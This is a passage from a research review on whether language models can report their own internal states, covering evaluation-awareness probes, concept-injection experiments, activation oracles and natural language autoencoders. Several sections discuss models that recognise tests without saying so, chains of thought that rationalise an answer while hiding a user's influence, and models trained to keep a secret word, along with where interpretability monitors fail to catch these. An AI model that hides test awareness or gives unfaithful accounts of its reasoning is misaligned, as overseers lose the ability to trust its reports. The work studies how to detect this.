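*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic to try to avoid the confound. Matching removes many shortcuts, but the wording that signals an evaluation still differs within every pair. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use prompt length or special tokens. These baselines would not show whether a probe detects words such as "eval".

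The better solution is to take the label from the model's behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27B Qwen model to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On MMLU questions, the model used the symbol 99.7% of the time, but only 0.1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation, so the symbol depends on more than the format of the question.

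The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the symbol from activations just before the model started reasoning. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. The best probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested, reached 0.66. One of the four directions scored 0.93 on a single dataset, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol there with an AUROC of 0.97.

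That same direction steered the model quite well. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of responses without steering, 40.8% when steered towards evaluation and 0.2% when steered away from it. Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely and unlikely text was also a poor detector that steered well, so successful steering wouldn't have established what the six-state probes detect. Donnelly and colleagues built all their probes on the original model. The later training may have changed how the model encodes evaluations, which could explain some of the low scores.

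### What a cleaner test would hold fixed

A cleaner test would keep the instruction the same in every prompt and let the state vary. For effort, researchers could give no instruction about length and measure how many tokens the model writes before answering. For self-assessed ability, they could let the model answer or pass, with the same penalty for a wrong answer each time. The questions would have to vary, because identical prompts produce identical activations at the last prompt token. The probe could then rely on a question's topic or difficulty instead of the model's state, so it would need to outperform a classifier trained on the text alone.

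The two designs have opposite weaknesses, so researchers could combine them by training a probe on pairs with the same question and different instructions, then testing it on different questions with no instruction. If a probe trained on "answer immediately" and "take your time" predicted how long the model would reason about an ordinary maths problem, recognising the instruction couldn't explain its success. A weaker check would be to train on several wordings and test on others. Reversing the usual words in some test prompts, as in "don't answer immediately", would strengthen it.

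## Tests of whether models can detect their own internal states

Researchers can also ask a model to report on its own activations, then check whether the report is right. Success would suggest a second-order process, which takes another of the model's computations as its input. If models have a special format for metacognition, it would most likely be found in such a process. Models pass some of these tests, but they could often have worked out the answer from the text. The best evidence for a second-order process is that some models can occasionally detect when researchers have tampered with their activations, though even that may require only a general signal that something is unusual.

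### Predicting labels computed from activations

In a neurofeedback experiment, people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. For example, someone looking at pictures of spiders may try to lower a fear score calculated from a brain recording. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to Llama and Qwen models, using sentences that describe moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. It has four steps:

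1. The researchers choose a layer of the model and a direction in its activation space.
2. They run each sentence through the model, average the activations over its tokens, and project the average onto the direction to get a score.
3. They convert the scores into labels, usually 0 for low and 1 for high.
4. They show the model a series of labelled sentences without explaining the labels, and ask it to label a new sentence.

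One direction came from a logistic regression trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, most of which overlapped little with the morality direction and had no obvious meaning.

Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels best when they came from the morality direction. It was less accurate when they came from principal components, especially the later ones, along which the activations vary little. Ji-An and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report span a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations.

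They also asked models to control their scores by imitating one of the labels, and measured the effect as

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and s is the standard deviation. Models that wrote their own sentences could shift their morality scores considerably. But writing about kindness is an easy way to produce "moral" activations, and it requires no access to them. In a stricter version, the researchers supplied the sentence as well, so the model could only change how it processed the text. The effects were then much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers. Even these may be a by-product of preparing to write something like the examples, as Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out.

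The control was also imprecise. When models wrote their own sentences, prompts designed to shift one of the first principal components usually shifted it less than prompts designed to shift other directions did.

### How much the text gives away

A model could predict the morality labels from the sentences alone, because those labelled 1 describe good behaviour. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the logistic regression. The resulting direction still gives every sentence a definite score, but the score is unrelated to morality. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters then did little better than always guessing the more common label.

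This supports the claim that the original success came from the meaning of the sentences. It is weaker evidence that the models can't read their own activations, because even a model with perfect access would have to work out from the examples which direction the researchers had chosen. Suppose the activations vary equally along m independent directions. An observer who sees them exactly, and estimates the chosen direction from the difference in means over n examples, labels new sentences with an accuracy of about

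1 − θ/π, where cos θ = 1.6 / √(2.5 + 4m/n)

With 256 examples, the accuracy is 79% if m is 100, but only 56% if m is 4,096, the number of entries in Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors. A model that scores near chance may therefore have had too few examples to identify the direction. Researchers could check this by giving a classifier the same number of examples along with the activations.

### Predicting the strength of a belief

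In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues applied neurofeedback to a property with less obvious cues in the text. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires a system to monitor its own beliefs. In a typical prompt, they told the model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asked who made it. This gave the model two candidate answers, its own (Nissan) and the false suggestion (Fiat).

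To measure how strongly the model represents each answer, the researchers used Patchscopes, the method that *NeuroFaith* used to describe activations in words. They decoded the activations at many tokens and layers while the model reasoned about the question. The score for an answer b is

BD(b) = (number of activations whose description mentions b) / (number of activations decoded)

These scores track something that affects behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the representation of the answer the model hadn't chosen, its preference shifted towards that answer in 67 to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

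They then sorted the scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label others. The table gives its accuracy on factual questions, along with two baselines from Singh and colleagues. The probe receives only the embeddings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", with no indication that the prompt contains a conflict.

| | Llama, own answer | Llama, suggested answer | Gemma, own answer | Gemma, suggested answer |
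|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the two names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with a chance level of 0.33, and the model was clearly above it. But the three labels weren't equally common in the test questions, so always guessing the most common one would sometimes have been more accurate. That baseline is a little unfair to the model, because its 30 examples contained equal numbers of each label, so it couldn't learn from them which label was most common in the test. With balanced test questions, the models were slightly above chance but still no better than the probes, which had the advantage of training on 450 examples instead of 30. The probes' results show that the names alone carry enough information to explain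 the models' accuracy, but not that the models relied on the names.

A more basic problem with calling this monitoring is that the activations that determined the right label came from a different run. The researchers calculated the scores from the reasoning the model wrote when it answered the questions, but in the labelling task the model writes only a label. At best, it is predicting how strongly an answer would feature in its reasoning if it reasoned about the question. An observer who knows that people rarely doubt famous facts could make the same prediction.

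Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations while keeping the text the same. Injecting a representation of the suggested answer into Gemma raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47%. The model must therefore have used information in its activations, as it does for every output. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have been judging the names themselves, and that the injection changed that judgement. In Llama, the injection shifted the labels for factual questions but had no effect on a second task about ambiguous pronouns, where the model's accuracy was barely above chance.

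### Asking models about injected concepts

Singh and colleagues argue that evidence of introspection must at least involve *privileged access*, meaning that the right answer can be predicted from the model's activations but not from the text. Taken literally, no label computed from an ordinary run can meet this condition, because the text determines the activations. The condition makes more sense as a limit on what a simple classifier can extract from the text. Injecting a vector into the activations avoids the problem, because the same text can then occur with different internal states.

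Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concept vectors added to their activations. To build a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a vector while the model read the question and answered it, and on control trials he added nothing.

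A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, the standard Claude models never falsely claimed to detect an injected thought. Some variants trained to avoid refusals did so often. No model that had received only pretraining succeeded more often than it made false claims.

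A detection rate of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the model's internal signal is weak, because the rate also depends on how readily the model answers "yes". If the signal is normally distributed, and an injection raises its mean without changing its spread, then a 20% detection rate with a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3%, which would lower the AUROC to about 0.77. These estimates may also be too low, because trials in which the model detected the injection but named the wrong concept didn't count as successes.

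### Why the yes/no question matters

Injecting the concept "love" into a model makes it more likely to write "love". This alone can produce the right answer to "What are you thinking about?" It doesn't help when the question is whether the model detects an injected thought, because the answer begins with "yes" or "no". Some further step has to turn the unexpected presence of the concept into a "yes".

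Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, the model can't have inferred the state from its own output, and the model must represent that it is in that state before describing it. To meet the last condition, the model needs something closer to a representation of "a thought about love", not just a representation of love. Lindsey says he doesn't demonstrate such metacognitive representations directly. The yes/no question provides only indirect evidence of them, and the extra step might represent only that the concept is out of place.

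Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The concept vectors didn't increase the model's "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence that they don't just make it say "yes" to everything. To test whether the model claims to detect a thought because this gives it an excuse to talk about the concept, he invited it to name a concept even if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. Random vectors worked less well. When scaled to the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, they led the model to claim detection in 9 of 100 trials.

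An injection could affect the model's writing without affecting its report. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it did not detect a thought and that the ocean remained calm. Its ability to detect injections also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses showed signs of the injected concept.

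### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it concerns where an answer came from. Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

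Injecting a different word before the answer, or injecting "bread" after it, didn't have this effect. This suggests that Claude compares the answer with something it computed earlier. But as the invented reasons show, a model can use its earlier activations and still give a false account of why it answered as it did.

This comparison involves two variables, the word in the answer and the word the model was going to say. A linear probe can't detect whether they match, as the earlier toy model showed, but a language model's attention can. Attention calculates a score of the form

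qᵀk

where the vector q comes from the current token and k from an earlier one. The score multiplies the two vectors, so it can be high when they match and low when they don't. Lindsey suggests that attention of this kind may be responsible, though he didn't trace the mechanism. If he is right, the model could write the result of the comparison into its activations as an ordinary linear signal.

This effect was strongest when injecting at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts did not produce it. Lindsey takes this as evidence for several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect internal states. Finding a representation behind one kind of report would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

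### Detecting an injection without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model falsely claimed to detect an injection in its 30 or 50 control trials. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

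The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. They tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, even though partial information about a concept such as "trumpets" should at least have produced guesses about music. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is wrong without detecting what it is, and name the right concept only because the steering pushes them towards it.

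Three further experiments support this:

- **A clue in the conversation.** When the researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, correct identification rose more than detection. At one layer, Qwen's identification rate went from 6.1 to 23.8%, whereas its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer.
- **Steering that stops early.** When the injection ended before Qwen began its answer, the detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often at the middle and later layers.
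- **The position of the guess.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

These results separate detection from identification, but a detector may still respond better to some concepts than to others. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The raw detection rates are also too high because they include some false agreement. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused some of their later tests on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, the steered model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of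 coherent trials. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so agreement alone doesn't explain the result at those layers.

### Unusual text and unusual activations

A model could detect an injection with the same mechanism it uses to detect a strange prompt, since both are unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

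When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected many real injections and made few false claims on control trials. But they also reported injected thoughts in response to the obsession prompts. They may have done so only because the options were limited, so the researchers added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama then performed close to chance and mostly reported an injected thought. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, and neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of manipulation. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either kind.

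The test may require more than detecting an internal state. A prompt about being obsessed with oceans presumably makes the model represent oceans more strongly, as an injection would. A model could detect this state perfectly and still fail to tell whether the text or an injection caused it. Singh and colleagues also found that the answers depended on the wording and the concept. They couldn't test the Claude models because the experiment requires access to the activations.

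Claude did somewhat better in a related experiment by Lindsey, who injected a word such as "bread" while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injected word didn't simply replace the text. But the model could do this without any record of where the word came from. The instruction to repeat the sentence may direct attention to early layers, which represent the text closely, while the instruction to name a thought may direct attention to later layers.

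### What would count as a separate process

Singh and colleagues consider reading out an internal state no more introspective than sentiment analysis, so they wouldn't call a model introspective just because it reliably distinguished injections from strange prompts. They require a second-order process that has its own circuits and can fail independently of first-order processing. To demonstrate this for confidence, researchers could disable the circuit behind a model's confidence reports and check that its answers stay the same. They would also need to show that the circuit takes the answering process as its input.

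A separate circuit for judging what a model knows is not enough to show that the model detects its own internal states. Lindsey describes earlier work in which the mechanism that determines whether a model knows about a person or thing appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. But the first mechanism may respond only to familiar names, without checking what the model retrieves. The model could then report confidently on a famous person even if the relevant fact were missing.

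A circuit that inspected other computations could still encode "low confidence" along a single direction, just as other circuits encode "French" or "sad". Meeting Singh and colleagues' criterion would therefore not show whether models encode properties of their own reasoning in a different format from other information.

### Whether models know their own abilities

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without looking at activations. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' actual performance. They define *individuated metacognition* as an ability, beyond what all models share, to assess one's own capabilities on particular questions without attempting them.

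The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. Moran and Whiting assumed that a model answers "yes" when a continuous signal passes a threshold and "no" otherwise, and estimated how strongly these signals correlated across models. A single shared factor explained most of the variation. The models differed mainly in how easy a question had to seem before they answered "yes".

They then took pairs of models in which one predicted that it could answer a question and the other predicted that it could not. If models have some knowledge of their own abilities, the one that predicted success should be more likely to answer correctly. It was only slightly more likely to, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for some models being better overall. A model's confidence therefore predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's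 own.

Mathematics looked like an exception, but only in pairs where one of the models had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the models with this training tried to solve it in their chain of thought, so their answers don't show that they could predict success before trying.

The comparison is most informative where models differ in which questions they get right. Moran and Whiting found that the models also mostly succeeded on the same questions, so each model may have had little distinctive ability to recognize. A single "yes" or "no" is also a coarse measure. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's own answer did, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information that the answer left out. But the classifier had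 learned from examples of success and failure, and training can also improve models' predictions of their own accuracy.

A shared estimate of difficulty is easy to explain as a first-order property, since it describes the question, not the model. If a linear probe could decode this estimate, researchers would learn how models encode difficulty, but not whether self-knowledge has a special format.

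### What reports can show about format

Detecting an arbitrary injection does require a non-linear step. A linear probe with weights w changes its score by αw·v when researchers inject a vector v at strength α. If they inject −v instead, the score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the vectors themselves, at a suitable strength. No single linear probe at the injection layer could treat both as abnormal. A detector would need something like

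‖x − μ‖²

which measures how far the activations x are from their expected value μ in any direction. Lindsey notes that one layer of a network could do this for a fixed μ by using a separate neuron for each direction it monitors. The real mechanism must be more complicated, because what counts as normal depends on the prompt.

But once the model has calculated how unusual its activations are, it can store the result linearly. By the time it answers in one word, it must have done so. A language model chooses between "yes" and "no" according to

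log [p(yes) / p(no)] = (u_yes − u_no) · x

where x is the final activation vector after rescaling, and u_yes and u_no are fixed vectors for the two words. The right-hand side is itself a linear probe. Any internal state that a model can correctly report with "yes" or "no" is therefore linearly decodable at the point where it answers. Successful reports are evidence against the idea that models encode what they know about themselves only non-linearly.

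Models' failures to report injections don't support that idea either. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials where their models denied detecting an injection, and applied the final readout to activations from earlier layers. In the middle layers, the ratio of p(yes) to p(no) was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials, before later layers lowered it. On questions where the answer was obviously "no", injections lowered the ratio, so they don't just favour "yes" in general. The models apparently had a linear signal of the injection and suppressed it.

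Training may set the threshold for reporting such a signal. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Macar and colleagues, which traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to a circuit for detecting anomalies. Adding one learned vector increased reports of injections by about 75% for new concepts and left the underlying computation largely unchanged. If a fixed vector can change how often a model reports a state, the absence of a report is poor evidence about how the model encodes that state. This fits the hypothesis much better when it is read as saying that models can't report these properties than when it is read as saying that they encode them non-linearly.

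An anomaly detector would probably not help with the professor's hint, because a model's activations are not abnormal when it reads an expert's opinion. To test for the kind of self-knowledge that faithfulness requires, researchers could inject a vector that favours answer B and ask the model whether anything had influenced its answer. They would keep the vector's strength the same and compare cases where it changed the answer with cases where the model would have chosen B anyway. The model's responses should differ between the two if it tracks what caused its answer, but not if it only detects anomalies.

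## Tools that describe activations in words

Researchers can also train a separate model to describe another model's activations. *Activation oracles* answer questions about activations, and *natural language autoencoders* turn an activation into a short text and then rebuild the activation from it. Both use an entire language model to read activations, so they can pick up information that no single direction encodes. If models encode properties of their own reasoning non-linearly, these tools should detect what linear probes miss. They have often recovered hidden content, such as a word that a model was keeping secret. They have been much worse at determining whether an influence changed the model's answer, and training oracles on questions about reasoning hasn't made them clearly better than linear probes.

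### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to accept activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector, followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the vector under study, the researchers replace h with

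h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The added vector therefore always has the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. Patchscopes also inserts activations into a prompt, but without training the model to read them.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some it answered questions about the model's system prompt, in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. None of these tasks was about the model's reasoning.

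The oracles nevertheless learned to find information that the text didn't contain. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. When asked for the word, the models gave replies that didn't reveal it. The oracle named the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

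Agreement between repeated answers is a useful sign that an oracle is right. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers per case on the secret-word task and kept only cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94% of the cases kept, but these were only 19% of the total.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combined two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector h and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ closer to h, and the researchers measure success as

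share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike the training of an oracle, this method doesn't require researchers to know in advance what an activation encodes.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They rebuilt a vector from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in about half of attempts.

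The descriptions also revealed that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this. However, the descriptions often invent details. Given a text about Korean royal records, a description might name a king whom the text doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens.

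A planned rhyme and a belief about being in a test are first-order properties, but one case came closer to the model's reasoning. The researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method that traces causal effects through the model supported this account, but it is only one example.

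### Telling a rationalised answer from an ordinary one

An oracle can answer correctly without detecting anything in the activations beyond the text. Most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it may recover the text from the activations and answer from that. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks where recovering the text from the activations doesn't help. In one task, a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, and the chain of thought justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these responses from ordinary ones.

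In the same study, the oracle did equally badly on a first-order property. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, the oracle repeated the same few numbers whatever the problem. Its failure on rationalised answers is therefore weak evidence that models encode properties of their own reasoning differently.

Bauer and colleagues think the sycophancy result was largely due to poor calibration, because oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every rationalised answer and 10% for every ordinary one. It always answers "No", so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1.0. On a similar task, they found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle's probabilities evidently contained some relevant information, though it may have detected only the model's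 uncertainty.

### Nine tasks about chains of thought

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published nine tasks for testing tools that interpret chains of thought, and most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B. They base their labels on many responses to reduce the effect of random sampling. To label whether the model is about to stop reasoning, for example, they generate 50 continuations from the same point. The label is "yes" if the reasoning ends 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of them, and "no" if it continues for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discard the rest of the cases.

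For tasks about hints, the researchers generate 50 responses with the hint and 50 without. They count a response as influenced if it gives the hinted answer and the hint made that answer more frequent for that question by about 30 percentage points or more. The comparison group is responses to questions where the hint made little difference.

The researchers compared probes with a classifier based on word frequencies and with GPT-5.2, which read the chain of thought. Scores in the table are the share of positive cases correctly identified multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, except where the table gives an AUROC. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, and getting 80% of each group right scores 0.64.

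| Question | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model about to stop reasoning? | Probes far ahead of GPT-5.2 | All probes above 0.90 (AUROC); GPT-5.2 worse than chance |
| Did a user's opinion change the answer? | Linear probe 0.81, GPT-5.2 0.83 | Both near chance |
| Did a professor's opinion change the answer? | Linear probe 0.66, GPT-5.2 up to 0.77 | Attention probe 0.67; GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46 |
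| How confident will the model later claim to be? | No method above 0.48 | All near chance |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Best method about 0.51 | Most barely above chance |

The result for stopping shows that linear probes can detect at least one property of the reasoning process very well, even on new material. However, stopping could also count as an intention, which would make it first-order, and the test set had only 58 examples. The probes outperformed GPT-5.2 partly because they were trained on labelled examples, of which GPT-5.2 was given at most a handful.

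In the hint experiments, the labels depend mostly on the question, so a probe can score well by identifying questions on which the model is uncertain. The results therefore don't show that probes detected the hint's effect. For the task about users' opinions, a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty during the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, the same as the oracle's score in Bauer and colleagues' test, which drew on the same collection of moral dilemmas.

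The labels also include many responses that the hint didn't change. If a model gives an answer 50% of the time without the professor's hint and 80% with it, about five in eight of the hinted answers would have been the same anyway, assuming the hint never steers the model away from that answer. The new material for this task contained only 20 questions, so differences between methods on this task are quite uncertain.

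Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on Ivanova and colleagues' tasks. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. If the activations contained much non-linear information about these properties, the oracles should have had an advantage, because they have the flexibility of a full language model. I think this is moderate evidence against the view that the properties are encoded non-linearly. However, Bauer and colleagues don't report the individual scores, and noisy labels could have limited both methods to the same score.

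### An influence without its effect

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (2026), Sood, an independent researcher, tested two published autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The models answered opinion questions with and without an influence, such as a sentence claiming that most people in a survey had chosen option C. Sood counted an answer as swayed if it changed to the suggested option. As in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study, the models always chose the most probable next token. Each model's autoencoder then described the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt.

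Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in these descriptions. It recovered the option that the influence favoured with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with 0.992. But it could barely predict whether the influence had changed the answer:

| Prediction based on | Influence: one person's preference | Influence: a survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
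| Model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the same activations | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no more informative than the answer alone, while a linear probe did much better for the survey influence. The activations therefore probably contained the relevant information. But the probe may have been detecting indecision again, since a model with no strong view is presumably easier to sway.

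The descriptions may have scored low partly because the classifier uses only words and word pairs. Sood also tried a language model as a judge, but it was unreliable. When Sood planted a unique word in every swayed description and no others, the judge picked the swayed description only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma.

On another dataset, the classifier used the descriptions to predict whether the model had been swayed, and its AUROC was 0.829 to 0.920. Sood attributes the higher scores to an easier test, because the dataset contained only 32 distinct claims and the model was swayed much more often.

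### Is some information harder to put into words?

A model could encode whether a hint changed its answer in a form that it can't easily express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that such forms exist. The researchers measured how small changes to an activation h affect the model's final activations at the same and later tokens, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

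J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the step that normally converts the model's activations into words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. An activation that points along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to say "soccer", either immediately or later in its output.

The researchers then built concept vectors using the method from Lindsey's experiments, and split each into a part made from up to 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance but had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. During processing, they swapped either the word part or the remainder of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the word part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59%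 of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

The remainder is still a fixed vector, so a linear probe could detect it even though it has little effect on reports. Information can therefore be hard to put into words even when it is linearly encoded, which would fit the gap between Sood's probe and the autoencoder's descriptions.

First-order properties can also be hard to report. When asked to continue a passage that called for an adjective, Claude chose one, but "adjective" wasn't among the top words in the readout of its activations. The word appeared only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. Similarly, a model that uses a hint might not represent "influenced by the hint" in a form it can express unless someone asks. The method also has directions only for single tokens, and no single token means "the hint changed my answer".

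An autoencoder may get around some of these limits because it learns to read activations instead of relying on how the model normally produces words. Its descriptions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in activations, whereas the word directions explain at most 10%. These figures come from different models and methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rule out that activations contain information no description can capture. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

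### What the training rewards

Autoencoders may also leave out the effect of an influence because training barely rewards including it. Suppose activations vary equally along 100 directions, and the averages for swayed and unswayed answers differ by three standard deviations along one of them. A probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98, but the difference would account for only about 2% of the variance, so an autoencoder could omit it and still explain 80%.

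Other yes-or-no properties would also account for little variance, but the model's answer has an advantage because of how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders. Before the main training, they used summaries of what a language model would need to predict the next words. The answer helps with that prediction, but the reason for it usually doesn't.

Sood tested this explanation by adding a sentence to each description that correctly stated whether the influence had changed the answer. The correct sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one did. Sood infers that training never rewarded descriptions for including this information. But the reconstructor may have seen too few such sentences during training to learn what they imply about the activations.

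Better training data helps oracles somewhat. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the system-prompt questions with these raised the oracle's average score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal, so unsuitable training data probably explains only part of the weakness.

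A serious concern is that these tools may still be guessing their answers from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles could sometimes identify why a model was about to backtrack. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the correct answers mostly restated keywords close to the activations. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the preceding text without activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle, though they don't regard this as strong evidence. Guessing from the text can't explain the secret-word results, because the word wasn't in the text.

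### Questions that one activation may not settle

Reading more activations helps when the relevant information is spread over many tokens. When the original oracle was asked why a model was about to backtrack, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was also better than Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text. But adding activations from the same response won't reveal what the model would have answered without a hint, unless the model computed that too. This could also explain the poor results on judging whether an answer is unusual. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that a single chain of thought contains information about the other answers the model might have given.

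A correct answer from the oracle wouldn't prove that the model had encoded what it would have answered without the influence, either. In Sood's experiment, the model always chooses the most probable token, so its answer without the influence depends only on the question. An oracle built from the same model could recover the question from the activations, answer it without the influence and compare the result with the answer the model gave. It could correctly identify a swayed answer this way without finding any record of the influence's effect.

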